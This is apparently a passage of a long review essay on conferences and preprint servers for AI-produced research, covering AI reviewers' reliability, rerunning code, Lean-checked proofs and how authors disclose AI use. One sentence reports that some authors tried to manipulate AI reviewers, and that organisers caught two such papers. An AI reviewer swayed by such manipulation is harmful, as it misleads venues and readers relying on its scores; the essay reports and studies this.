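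Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington, commented on the conference in Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems as authors* (2025). Knott saw nothing wrong with it as an experiment on AI authors and reviewers, but feared that journalists or the public would mistake it for one presenting substantive research. Such an experiment can be useful even if it rejects good papers and accepts bad ones, as long as somebody learns from it, but a venue must judge papers much more accurately if other researchers are to build on them.

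### Later conferences and standing servers

The conference's website lists only the 2025 edition. Its closest successor is the Conference For AI Scientists (CAISc), which the Indian research group Lossfunk and the Indian university BITS Pilani organised for July 2026. CAISc let authors choose whether their paper would count as an archival publication. According to its call for papers, human experts would do the final evaluation in both tracks, and in the open-ended track a panel of AI models would review the papers first.

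Human experts also made the final decisions at the International Conference on AI Scientists, held in Beijing in November 2025. Pan and colleagues compared these decisions with the AI reviewers' scores. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher AI score about 78% of the time. That makes the scores useful for sorting submissions but too error-prone for final decisions. The experts at Agents4Science couldn't see the AI reviews, which made its test better in that respect. If the Beijing experts could see them, some of the agreement may be because the AI reviews influenced their decisions.

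That conference ran on AiraXiv, one of several permanent servers for AI-produced research. AiraXiv automatically screens papers for harmful content and then generates a review, which took about ten hours on average during the conference. Its designers intend the review as advice, and papers don't have to pass it to be on the server. Authors can submit revised versions, and did so for about 19% of the conference submissions. The revised versions generally got higher AI scores, which may mean that the papers improved or only that the authors had learnt what raises the scores.

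Two other servers have nearly identical names. A research group proposed aiXiv in 2025, but it was still not operating several months later. AIxiv is an unrelated website where people can post research done mostly or entirely with AI, "without stigma". Authors can have GPT-4o, a model from 2024, review a paper and score it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as methodology and novelty. The review stays attached to the paper permanently. It is supposed to flag fabricated results, but a model that sees only the finished paper is unlikely to spot plausible invented data.

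clawXiv is for AI agents themselves. An agent posts through a programming interface and identifies itself with a secret key, according to martinreviewer3, in *clawxiv-api*, a guide for agents. The key shows which account posted a paper and nothing about whether the paper is any good. Hidalgo's Journal of AI-Generated Papers relies on endorsements from its members. ai.viXra, which opened in March 2025, is a branch of viXra, an archive known for accepting almost anything, and screens papers very lightly.

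Little public information exists about how many papers these servers hold, and even less about whether anyone cites those papers. The most reliable figure is AiraXiv's 114 conference submissions, which came from a conference with a deadline and a programme. arXiv receives more papers than that in an average couple of hours. AI-produced papers can easily be posted on these servers, but the servers have not yet been shown to make a paper more credible.

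### AI reviewers as gatekeepers

The Agents4Science figures are for 2025 models, and Anthropic alone released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested twenty current models on papers awaiting a decision at ICLR 2027, so no model could have learnt the outcome in training. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Claude Opus rated as acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between the February and September versions. Between two versions of Gemini, the share differed by 53 points on 60 papers.

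Instructions didn't solve the problem. Guo told both versions of Opus that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to rate papers accordingly. On a sample of about two dozen papers, the older version rated 92% as accepts and the newer one 12%. A venue that set a fixed passing score in February, as Agents4Science did with its 4.0, would have gone from accepting most papers to rejecting most of them by September without changing its rules.

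Much of the shift came from the written criticism. After a third model had rewritten the reviews in neutral language, the newer Opus's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version. A model that checked these criticisms against the papers found support in the text for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's, so the additional ones generally weren't invented. A more capable reviewer can apparently find many more real faults in the same paper, and a venue then has to decide how many it will accept.

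The models' rankings of papers were more stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two versions of Opus. The rankings also compare well with human judgement, but this is a weak test because human reviewers agree little with each other. Across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. On samples of 99 to 119 papers, three of the models predicted the average rating of two human reviewers somewhat better than a third human did, although the samples are too small to rule out a tie.

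So a venue could reasonably use AI reviewers to rank submissions and accept a fixed proportion, but the reviewers may misjudge the best papers. Guo also tested them on papers that had won awards at leading conferences, excluding any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 16 out of 20 of them one of the two lowest ratings, and it typically ranked them no higher than ordinary submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did better, but Gemini still gave 6 of 16 a rating on the reject side. These results give some support to Verspoor's worry about the edge of knowledge, at least for the models that couldn't tell an outstanding paper from an average one.

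Using several models as reviewers helps less than one might hope. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Together, eight models from different companies missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as two or three human reviewers would. When the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores.

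Shared errors explain why. Suppose each reviewer's score has an error of the same typical size, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average error of *n* reviewers, as a fraction of the variance for one, is

*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*

If the errors are independent (*r* = 0), eight reviewers reduce the variance to about 13% of its original value. If *r* is 0.3, eight reviewers reduce it only to 39%, and even a thousand would leave it above 30%. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share errors, so adding more of them soon stops helping. People share biases too, but a reviewer who has spent years on one method can bring knowledge that the rest of the panel lacks.

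Some weaknesses are missing because models can produce the important criticisms but have trouble picking them out from the unimportant ones. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) had a model generate a large pool of criticisms for each of ten papers, then fill the gaps after duplicates were removed. The pool covered 78.7% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. A perfect selection of 32 criticisms out of 256 would have preserved essentially all of that coverage, but when a model chose the 32 using only the paper, coverage fell to between 40% and 44%.

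These studies mostly measure success by agreement with human reviewers, who miss many errors. In an experiment cited by *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper at a major machine learning conference. The main figure from Wei and colleagues doesn't count real errors that an AI reviewer finds but people missed. AI reviewers may therefore be better at catching errors than at deciding which papers to accept.

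A venue should also be careful with high consistency scores. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had two models each grade research by AI agents four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Astra rejected every submission at one of the first two requirements, which makes it easy to be consistent about the later ones.

Acceptance rates can depend heavily on which AI model reviews the papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* had six models review the same 150 ICLR papers. Three of the models each rated at least 96% of them "weak accept" or better, while Claude Haiku did so for 7%. What authors declare about their use of AI can also affect AI reviews, and the interpretability workshop found that AI reviewers judged AI-generated papers more favourably than human reviewers did. Some authors have tried to manipulate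 AI reviewers. The Agents4Science organisers caught two such papers and accepted neither.

Several mainstream conferences give AI reviewers a smaller role. The call for papers for AISTATS 2027, a conference on AI and statistics, promises authors an AI review alongside the human ones. At the 2026 edition of BOSC, a conference on open-source software for biology, the organisers used AI to check that links worked, that a project's licence matched the one its authors had declared, and that a talk wasn't a repeat of an earlier one, while people made the decisions. The organisers' *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) explains that AI suited this work because simple rule-based software would have missed too much, but that even these mechanical criteria sometimes didn't fit an unusual submission.

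### Running the work again

A reviewer who only reads a paper is judging a description of the research, but for computational work, a venue can also run the code and compare the output with the reported results. AutoXiv, an early-stage preprint server, supports such checks by requiring every submission to link to public code and specify the exact version, so authors can't quietly change the program after someone finds a mistake.

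CAISc's track for verifiable problems used a stricter check. If an author submits a new way to pack shapes into a space, a program can quickly confirm that no two shapes overlap and that the total beats the record. The check doesn't depend on how the agent found the arrangement or whether the agent's account of its reasoning is true.

Most experiments can't be checked so completely. For the invented paper on how a language model tracks who is holding a key, rerunning the code would expose made-up numbers and a program that doesn't do what the paper describes. It would not reveal discarded runs unless the venue also had the logs, and it would reproduce any mistake in the design. For example, if all the test stories happened to mention the key's holder last, the network might only be tracking the last name, and rerunning the code would give the same misleading result.

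Fresh data are a better test of such a result. A venue could ask an independent agent to write new stories, or to repeat the experiment from the paper's description without seeing the original code. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a fair variation and whether a partial failure refutes the claim. Repeating a large training run may also cost as much as the original, and no venue for AI-produced research has announced a budget for that.

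### A brief for people and an appendix for machines

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes reorganising review around such checks. Every submission would consist of a 1,500-word brief presenting the idea and arguing for its value, and an appendix of unlimited length with the procedures, data, results, related work and discussion. AI models would verify the appendix by recomputing the statistics, rerunning the code and querying the data. Human reviewers would read the brief alongside the models' checklist and decide whether the project was worth pursuing, whether the approach was convincing and whether the likely gains justified the effort.

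Kostakos argues that reviewers should stop spending time on fluent text because it no longer shows that the research behind it was careful. AI systems will increasingly write papers for other AI systems to review, and Kostakos wants people to steer that process by providing a reward function, the signal that defines which results a learning system aims for.

Reviewers could favour an exciting pitch over careful work. Kostakos replies that a paper would have to pass both the models' check and human review, and that rerunning an analysis tests it far better than a tired reviewer skimming the methods. This is persuasive for errors in the calculations but less so for errors in design, which both checks could miss. The models would confirm that the analysis produces the stated numbers, but the reviewers might never see a detail deep in the appendix that makes those numbers irrelevant. Kostakos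 does ask reviewers to judge whether the approach is convincing, but 1,500 words leave little room for the evidence they would need.

The division of labour also assumes that machines are worst at judging what is worthwhile. *InsightPro* (2026) offers some evidence against this. Three human experts and several models scored 72 AI-generated research ideas. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. The model matched the experts on importance and novelty and fell short only on soundness, which Kostakos would hand to machines. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Kostakos would have the models run code rather than judge a plan. Kostakos can also reply that choosing a field's goals is a matter of values, and that the people who will live with the consequences ought to do it even if a model could predict their choices.

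*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that current AI reviewers lean towards a paper's appendix, which is a problem in ordinary review but useful in this scheme. Kostakos does not say who would audit the verifying models. Experts would presumably have to check a sample of appendices by hand, so some of the close reading that the proposal is meant to abolish would continue.

### Proofs that a computer can check

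Mathematics has the most reliable check of any field. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Readers who trust the kernel don't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 197 days to read at one line per second without stopping. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann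 Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it by computer.

Mathematicians might have spent years looking for a gap in an ordinary proof of that length. The AI's role in this one made no difference to how much anyone should believe the result. A venue that accepted only proofs checked in Lean could take any number of submissions from any person or agent and never publish an invalid argument, as long as Lean's kernel was sound.

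It would still need people for several things. Lean checks that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, but a person has to confirm that this formal statement means what the authors claim in English. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and uses standard definitions that many mathematicians have examined. But an agent that invents a new theory writes its own definitions, and if one of them contains a mistake, Lean may verify a true theorem that is of no interest.

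Mathematicians also recognized the importance of the Riemann hypothesis without waiting for a proof, but most theorems have no such history. An AI system could generate many valid new theorems, and the kernel would accept trivial ones as readily as profound ones. Mathematicians also usually want a proof to show them why a statement is true and what else the method could do. Verification doesn't provide this, so somebody has to turn 76,000 lines of code into ideas that people can use.

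Outside mathematics, most claims have no formal proof. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, borrows another practice from the Lean community. Mathematicians planning a large Lean project often start with a blueprint, a diagram that breaks the theorem into smaller claims and shows which depend on which, so that many people can work on separate pieces. Ma proposes that authors in other fields attach something similar to their papers. It would list the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and mark each link between them, for example that a particular experiment supports a claim.

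Each reader of a normal paper has to reconstruct that structure from the prose, whereas with a blueprint the author lays it out once. A reviewer or an AI model could then take a single link and check whether the experiment supports the claim, without holding the whole argument in mind. Ma promises easier inspection, not certainty. But an agent can generate a tidy blueprint as easily as tidy prose, including links that look reasonable but don't hold. Blueprints would make such links easier to find, but someone would still have to look for them.

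### Who bears the cost of checking

Ma argues more broadly that the effort of producing a plausible paper used to keep many bad ones from reaching reviewers, and that AI has removed most of that effort without reducing the effort of verification as much. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve this. Careless authors can keep using unreliable systems however good the best ones become, and better generation lets one person produce many more papers, each of which someone has to verify separately.

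A community can keep up only if the number of papers multiplied by the cost of checking each one stays within the time its experts have. Suppose mainstream venues receive *N*₁ papers that take *c*₁ hours each to check, a separate venue receives *N*₂ papers that take *c*₂ hours each, and the same experts, with *H* hours between them, review for both. The condition is then

*N*₁*c*₁ + *N*₂*c*₂ ≤ *H*

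A separate venue can relieve the experts only if it makes *c*₂ lower than *c*₁ or raises *H* by bringing in new reviewers. If it attracts papers that nobody would have submitted elsewhere, *N*₂ grows while *N*₁ stays the same, and the experts are worse off.

Giving every complete submission three human reviews would have taken 759 reviews. Agents4Science needed only about a tenth of that because it used AI scores to eliminate 174 papers. It did less to find new reviewers. Its expert advisory board included a programme chair of ICLR 2025 and the chief editor of *Nature Biotechnology*, the sort of people mainstream venues are short of. Any paper that its authors then submitted elsewhere would also need a second set of reviewers.

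AI reviews cost very little, about 5.8 cents each for the 23,652 in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*. At that price, three reviews for each of the 17,087 papers in ACL Rolling Review's May cycle would have cost about $3,000. But a venue also has to know whether its AI reviewers are any good, and Guo's results imply that it would have to retest them against human decisions whenever a company replaced the model. That testing takes expert time, though much less than reviewing every paper would.

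Papers are also getting easier to generate. Pan and colleagues cite one automated system that can write more than 100 papers in about ten days. Giving each of 100 papers three human reviews would take 60 reviewers if each reviewed five papers, as ICLR reviewers did in 2026. Recruiting could not plausibly keep pace with a few dozen such systems, so a separate venue that relies on human reviewers would need to limit what it accepts for review or stop promising that an expert reads each paper.

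Unlike most AI-produced research, solutions to verifiable problems and Lean proofs are harder to produce than to check. An agent may spend days of computing time looking for a better packing or a proof, and a program can then test the result with little computation. A separate venue could accept many such results without overworking anyone, provided that people chose the problems. Open-ended experiments, which make up most submissions to machine learning conferences, are much harder to accommodate. For these, a venue could shift more of the work to authors by requiring complete logs, code that runs and a replication by someone outside the project before review.

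## How often authors disclose AI use and how reviewers respond

Organisers who want to sort papers by the AI's role mostly have to rely on what authors report, because no one else saw how the work was done. Many conferences and journals already ask for AI-use statements, and several researchers have studied how often authors provide them and whether those who disclose AI use get lower ratings.

### What authors have to declare

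ICLR's 2026 rules on disclosing AI use were ambiguous, and researchers read them differently. Leysen et al., in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took them to require disclosure of any use of a language model. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, read them as requiring a statement only where a model had played a "significant role", which left authors to decide what was significant. For 2027, the chairs require every submission to include a section on AI use, covering tasks such as implementing methods, interpreting results and helping with proofs.

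Leysen and colleagues read this section in 160 randomly drawn submissions. One mentioned AI only as part of the paper's method. They grouped the other 159 by the most that the authors said AI had done:

| Most extensive use reported | Papers | Example of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 61 | "light language editing, readability polishing" |
| Code | 37 | "debugging code" |
| Research help | 37 | "feedback on conceptual framing, experimental design" |
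| Agent working largely alone | 24 | "setting up experiments, inspecting results" |

Most authors wrote that the AI "assisted" or that it "helped" run experiments. Those words could describe an agent that fixed one broken script or one that ran every experiment overnight. Similarly, "assist with writing this paper" could mean just correcting the grammar, or it could include doing the research that the paper reports. Leysen and colleagues assigned each vague statement to the lowest level of AI use it could describe, so the true number of papers in the last row may be higher than 24. A few authors were more explicit, including one team that wrote that an AI assistant "executed the runs on the authors' hardware".

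Leysen and colleagues use some vague wording in their own AI-use statement. They write that Claude "helped design the experiments" and "assisted with the analysis", although they also state plainly that it wrote the code and drafted the text. An organiser using Feige's four classes could not tell from the word "helped" whether a paper belonged under *AI acknowledged* or *AI as the main contributor*.

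SODA, a leading conference on algorithms, also required disclosure for 2027. Kretschmer, who served on the programme committee, argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that the rule was so vague that it was effectively useless. At least 12 of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. One team admitted in its reply to the reviewers that it had never read its own submission. Even among well-intentioned authors, only a few gave enough detail to be useful. Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements.

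### Counting the statements

The largest count of AI-use disclosures in computer science is in Arati Mohapatra and Danish Pruthi's *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for AI-use statements in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. The model's answers matched those of human readers on all 100 papers in a test set. It found statements in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the ICLR figure includes rejected and withdrawn papers, and because EMNLP let authors disclose AI use in a submission checklist, whereas ICLR encouraged a separate section in the paper.

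These percentages don't show how many of the authors who said nothing had used AI. In the ICLR 2027 sample, none of the 160 papers reported using no AI. If even 2% of authors had made such a declaration, a sample of that size would very probably have included at least one. AI use surely grew over the year, but few of the 36% who said nothing in 2026 seem likely to have avoided it.

Authors also tended to disclose the uses that readers care least about. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, and proposing hypotheses scored 3.54. Editing for readability was among the lowest. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data, partly because far more people use AI to edit a paper than to generate a dataset.

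Some of the statements were plainly for show. Word for word, the same statement appeared in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common, claiming that the model had not contributed to the ideas, methods or experimental design. It may be true of some of those papers, but nobody wrote it to describe a particular one, and Pangram's detector classed the statement itself as AI-generated.

Medical authors disclosed AI use much less often, at least in 2024. That April, BMJ Group began requiring authors to declare it. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) examined the 25,114 research papers that BMJ Group's 49 biomedical journals received from April to November. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them, or 5.7%. Most said they had used it to improve their writing, and authors reported AI-written code in only 15 papers.

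Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. By August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged AI.

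For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, checked by hand every new arXiv paper in classical analysis and representation theory over five days in September. Of the 152 papers, 85 had no AI statement, 6 declared that no AI was used, 8 disclosed using it only for tasks such as language or figures, and 53, about a third, disclosed using it for the mathematics, the part that matters most to mathematicians. ICLR's statements, by contrast, mostly disclose using AI for polishing.

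De Bie then emailed every paper's authors, asking them to add a statement or clarify an existing one. By mid-October, 33 replies had arrived. Several authors promised to include a statement in their next revision, while some refused on principle to name the model they had used. De Bie believes that the one-third figure underestimates actual use, but this can't be confirmed by counting statements, because a paper without one may or may not have involved AI.

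### Estimating what authors leave out

To measure concealment, researchers have to compare disclosure statements with other evidence of AI use. AlFayyad and colleagues compared their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. The gap is too large to ignore, but the two numbers measure different things. Someone who asked a chatbot one question last year counts as a user in such a survey, but may have written the submitted paper without any AI.

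Estimates from the text of papers avoid this problem. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (He and Bu, 2025) analysed 5,114 journals, 70% of which had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. A full-text search of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 found 76 that disclosed the use of AI writing tools. *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that this was about one in 40 of the papers suspected of using them. Leysen and colleagues cite the same ratio for early 2025, when about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

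Physics World also reports the study's finding that AI use did not differ significantly between journals with and without disclosure policies, and suggests that authors are ignoring the requirement. The 76 papers are much better evidence for that conclusion than the comparison is. A disclosure policy permits AI use, so AI use need not fall even if every author complies.

*What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a post by a blogger who edits an astrophysics journal, discusses a study that found language-model assistance in more than half of recent astronomy papers and a declaration in only a tiny fraction of them. The researchers looked for words that had become unusually common. Converting that into a percentage of papers requires assuming how common the words would have been without language models, which nobody has been able to observe since November 2022.

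A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a word appears in a share *q* of papers today, would have appeared in a share *p* without language models, and appears in a share *a* of the papers that had a model's help. The proportion of assisted papers, *s*, is then

*s* = (*q* − *p*) / (*a* − *p*)

Researchers can observe only *q*. If it is 12%, and they assume that *p* is 4% and *a* is 20%, they would estimate that half of all papers had AI help. If *a* is really 44%, the share is 20%. Counting more papers would make the estimate of *q* more precise but would not narrow this range. Real studies combine many words and model the trends carefully, but they still need values for the frequencies that researchers can't observe.

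The method also gives a proportion for a whole field, so it can't identify which authors failed to disclose AI use. Because it measures prose, it misses AI use in the research itself. It also counts authors who broke no disclosure rule. Li notes that ACM, Elsevier, Springer Nature and NeurIPS all exempt grammar and spelling tools from disclosure, and a language model used for grammar can leave traces in a paper's vocabulary.

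Still, many researchers admit that they don't always disclose their AI use. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which around a third of respondents had never disclosed their use of AI when publishing. Li cites a 2025 survey of 5,000 researchers in which 17% of mid-career respondents said they had let AI write part of a paper without disclosing it. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* describes mathematicians who use AI daily and recommend it to colleagues, but hesitate to mention it in a paper because others might judge them.

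### One paper with several statements

To test whether such fears are justified for AI reviewers, Leysen and colleagues took 150 of the ICLR 2027 submissions and made up to nine versions of each, changing only the text of the AI-use section. In one version, the authors declared that they had used no AI. Others described help with writing, AI-written code, or help with the research. The agent version described an AI agent doing most of the work, from planning the experiments to drafting the text, while the authors reviewed each step. Three variants of it named the agent as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The last version described AI doing all the work.

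Six AI reviewers rated the papers, producing 23,652 reviews in total. Five were language models, and the sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They used a form based on ICLR's, with an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of two, and reviewed each version twice. The language models gave only a rating in one setting and wrote a review before rating in the other. Claude Sonnet and Gemini Argon were tested on only four of the statements to save money.

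When authors reported AI help with writing, code or research, average ratings differed from those for the no-AI version by −0.07 to +0.13 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A small penalty remains possible, but the confidence intervals rule out one much larger than 0.2 points.

Reviewers responded differently to the other two statements. The table shows the average change in rating compared with the no-AI version. An asterisk marks the significant results for the agent statement, and all the results for the AI-author statement were significant.

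| AI reviewer | Agent: rating only | Agent: review first | AI author: rating only | AI author: review first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11* | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19* | −0.13* | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48* | −0.32* | −0.52 | −0.43 |

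Flash took more than four points off an AI-authored paper when it gave only a rating, enough to turn a typical accept into a borderline reject. It took off half a point when it wrote a review first. Listing a paper's strengths and weaknesses may have focused the model on the research, although Pro showed no such change.

Naming the agent could increase the penalty. Haiku did not significantly penalise an unnamed agent, but it did when the authors named the agent as ChatGPT or Gemini and Haiku gave only a rating. Feige's plan would require authors to name their tools, so this could be a problem for a conference that used AI reviewers.

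The experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use, so it is hard to know what the reviewers were reacting to. Among the statements that reported AI use, only the AI-author statement did not say that the authors took responsibility for the content, and the reviewers may have been penalising that omission. The agent statement was also franker than most real ones, and an author who writes that AI "helped" with the experiments might avoid the penalty entirely. The language models ran at low reasoning effort, all the papers came from one conference, and none of the reviewers was an OpenAI model.

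A lower rating could be reasonable if agents make more hidden mistakes than people do, because a reviewer who can't open the code might sensibly trust the agents' experiments less. Leysen and colleagues reply that a reviewer with such doubts should examine the evidence, code and data more closely, whereas these models lowered the rating without checking anything. They compare this to marking a paper down because a master's student collected the data. The experiment didn't measure how well the AI's declared role predicts errors, so it can't show whether the comparison is fair. But even an accurate penalty would lead authors to understate the AI's role, and their disclosures would then no longer help predict errors.

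### From a lower rating to a rejection

Leysen and colleagues tested whether losing only a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale could get a paper rejected. They simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer rates all 150 papers and the organisers accept the 41 with the highest ratings, based on ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%.

At first, every paper carries the no-AI statement. The simulation then takes one accepted paper at a time, gives it the agent statement and replaces its rating with one from a review of that version. If the paper now ranks below the best rejected paper, the conference rejects it. AI reviewers are inconsistent, so some papers would be rejected after a second review even if nothing had changed. The control therefore uses the rating from the paper's other no-AI review instead. The effect of the agent statement is the share of accepted papers rejected with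 it minus the share rejected in the control.

When the reviewers gave only a rating, the agent statement raised the rejection rate for accepted papers by 13 percentage points for Jev, 16 for Argon and 18 for Sonnet. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet runs from 7 to 33 points. When the reviewers wrote a review first, the increase was 8 points for Argon and 10 for Sonnet, but Sonnet's was not statistically significant. For Haiku, Flash and Pro, the rejection rate was at most 4 points higher than in the control.

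How a venue uses the ratings can matter more than the size of the penalty. Jev's most likely rating must be one of the form's six levels, so a slight loss of confidence usually leaves it unchanged. But a venue could average Jev's probabilities into a finer score, such as 8.31. The agent statement lowered this score for 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average. Many accepted papers were just above the cut-off, so the extra rejections rose from 13 percentage points with the most likely rating to 77 with the finer score. An organiser who adopted the finer score to avoid ties would unintentionally make honest disclosure much more likely to lead to rejection.

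A real conference has several reviewers for each paper and an area chair who weighs their opinions, which would probably dilute one model's bias. In the simulation, only one author at a time reports agentic work, while all the others report no AI use. No paper in the real sample reported agentic work. The comparison may still be close to reality, because most ICLR authors report some kind of assistance, and assistance drew no measurable penalty. If everyone reported agentic work and lost the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same.

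### How people respond

The evidence on human readers is mixed, and little of it comes from peer review. Leysen and colleagues cite Schilke and Reimann (2025), who found that people place less trust in those who disclose AI use, and Reif and colleagues (2025), who found that people see known AI users as less competent. Both findings are about how people judge a person, but reviewers also judge the work.

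Studies of written work suggest that the penalty for disclosing AI use depends on how much the AI did. In a controlled experiment cited by Li, disclosing AI assistance lowered readers' average ratings and made readers disagree more. Both effects were stronger when the AI had generated content than when it had done minor editing. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" hurts headlines mainly because readers assume that a machine did everything. If reviewers make the same assumption, they could overestimate the AI's role when an author writes only that it "assisted", which would be a reason for authors to be specific.

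Other researchers found no penalty. Akpinar and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning experts three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one generated by a model, and one written by people and edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than did those who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that the fully generated version still came last for quality and trust. Hazra and colleagues (2026) found that whether AI had generated an abstract's text did not affect decisions to accept it.

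These results may be less contradictory than they look. In the trust experiments, readers who see no disclosure often assume that the author worked alone. Akpinar's experts knew that some of the abstracts were machine-made, so without a disclosure they would be suspicious. As more researchers come to assume that every paper involved AI, a statement that AI only polished the language could even reassure them, though a statement that an agent ran the experiments probably would not.

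In a study of actual reviews, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings when a detector found AI-generated text in them. They found no such difference for strong papers. The study examined the papers' text rather than authors' disclosures, and the weak papers with AI text may have had other faults.

As of November 2026, Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. A large conference could run such a test fairly easily by showing the statement to a random half of each paper's reviewers. If human ratings have a standard deviation of two points on ICLR's scale, about 400 reviews in each group, a small fraction of what ICLR collects, would usually be enough to detect a penalty of 0.4 points.

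### Rules for authors but not for reviewers

Guanlin Li argues that the problem lies in the rules as well as in the prejudices of individual reviewers. Li examined 15 policy documents from ten organisations, including five large publishers and four AI conferences. Nine of the ten require disclosure, and the other bans text from language models. They tell authors when to disclose and usually where, but none tells reviewers how to take a disclosure into account. In its 2026 guide, ICLR asked reviewers to alert the area chair if they suspected an author of hiding AI use, but gave no advice on what to do when an author had disclosed it.

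Only Wiley promises authors any protection. Its guidelines state that "AI use in manuscript development is not grounds for rejection", but they are addressed to authors, and Li found nothing equivalent in Wiley's instructions to reviewers. None of the organisations offers a specific way to appeal if an author thinks a disclosure led to an unfair decision. A reviewer can therefore mark down an author who honestly discloses AI use, out of contempt for people who use AI or opposition to the technology, without breaking any rule. Authors learn to disclose less because they risk little by leaving AI use out.

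Li searched only public documents, so editors may be giving reviewers better advice in private. The study also predates ICLR's 2027 rules. Its main point still fits the experiment by Leysen and colleagues, in which the AI reviewers had to decide for themselves what an agent's involvement meant and came to different conclusions.

Li proposes four safeguards. Reviewer guidelines should say that disclosed AI use is not in itself a reason to reject a paper or lower its score. They should explain how to read a disclosure statement, and they should apply the same protection to every level of AI use, so that a reviewer must name a specific concern about the work to penalise a paper. Authors should also have a way to complain.

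Requiring reviewers to state a specific concern is the most useful of these proposals, because an area chair can check whether a review contains one. The complaints channel would be hard to use because a rejected author has only one paper and a handful of reviews, and Leysen and colleagues needed pairs of otherwise identical papers to detect the bias. Li also wants reviewers to treat disclosure as evidence of integrity, which is generous given the 95 submissions that shared a statement.

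### Better forms, hidden statements and a separate track

Several groups are trying to make AI disclosure statements more informative. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, are consulting researchers worldwide on a common disclosure format for journal articles. Under their draft, authors would disclose any AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement", even if a person later verified the result, and would classify it under 18 research tasks, from generating ideas to editing. Spellchecking and polishing would be exempt. A final round of consultation, running into early 2027, is meant to produce a "Vancouver Standard".

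The draft also raises the possibility of compulsory "null" statements, in which authors declare that they made no substantive use of AI. Readers could then tell authors who made no such use from those who forgot to disclose it. A list of tasks still wouldn't show how much the AI helped, because an author can tick "quantitative analysis" whether the AI suggested one test or ran them all.

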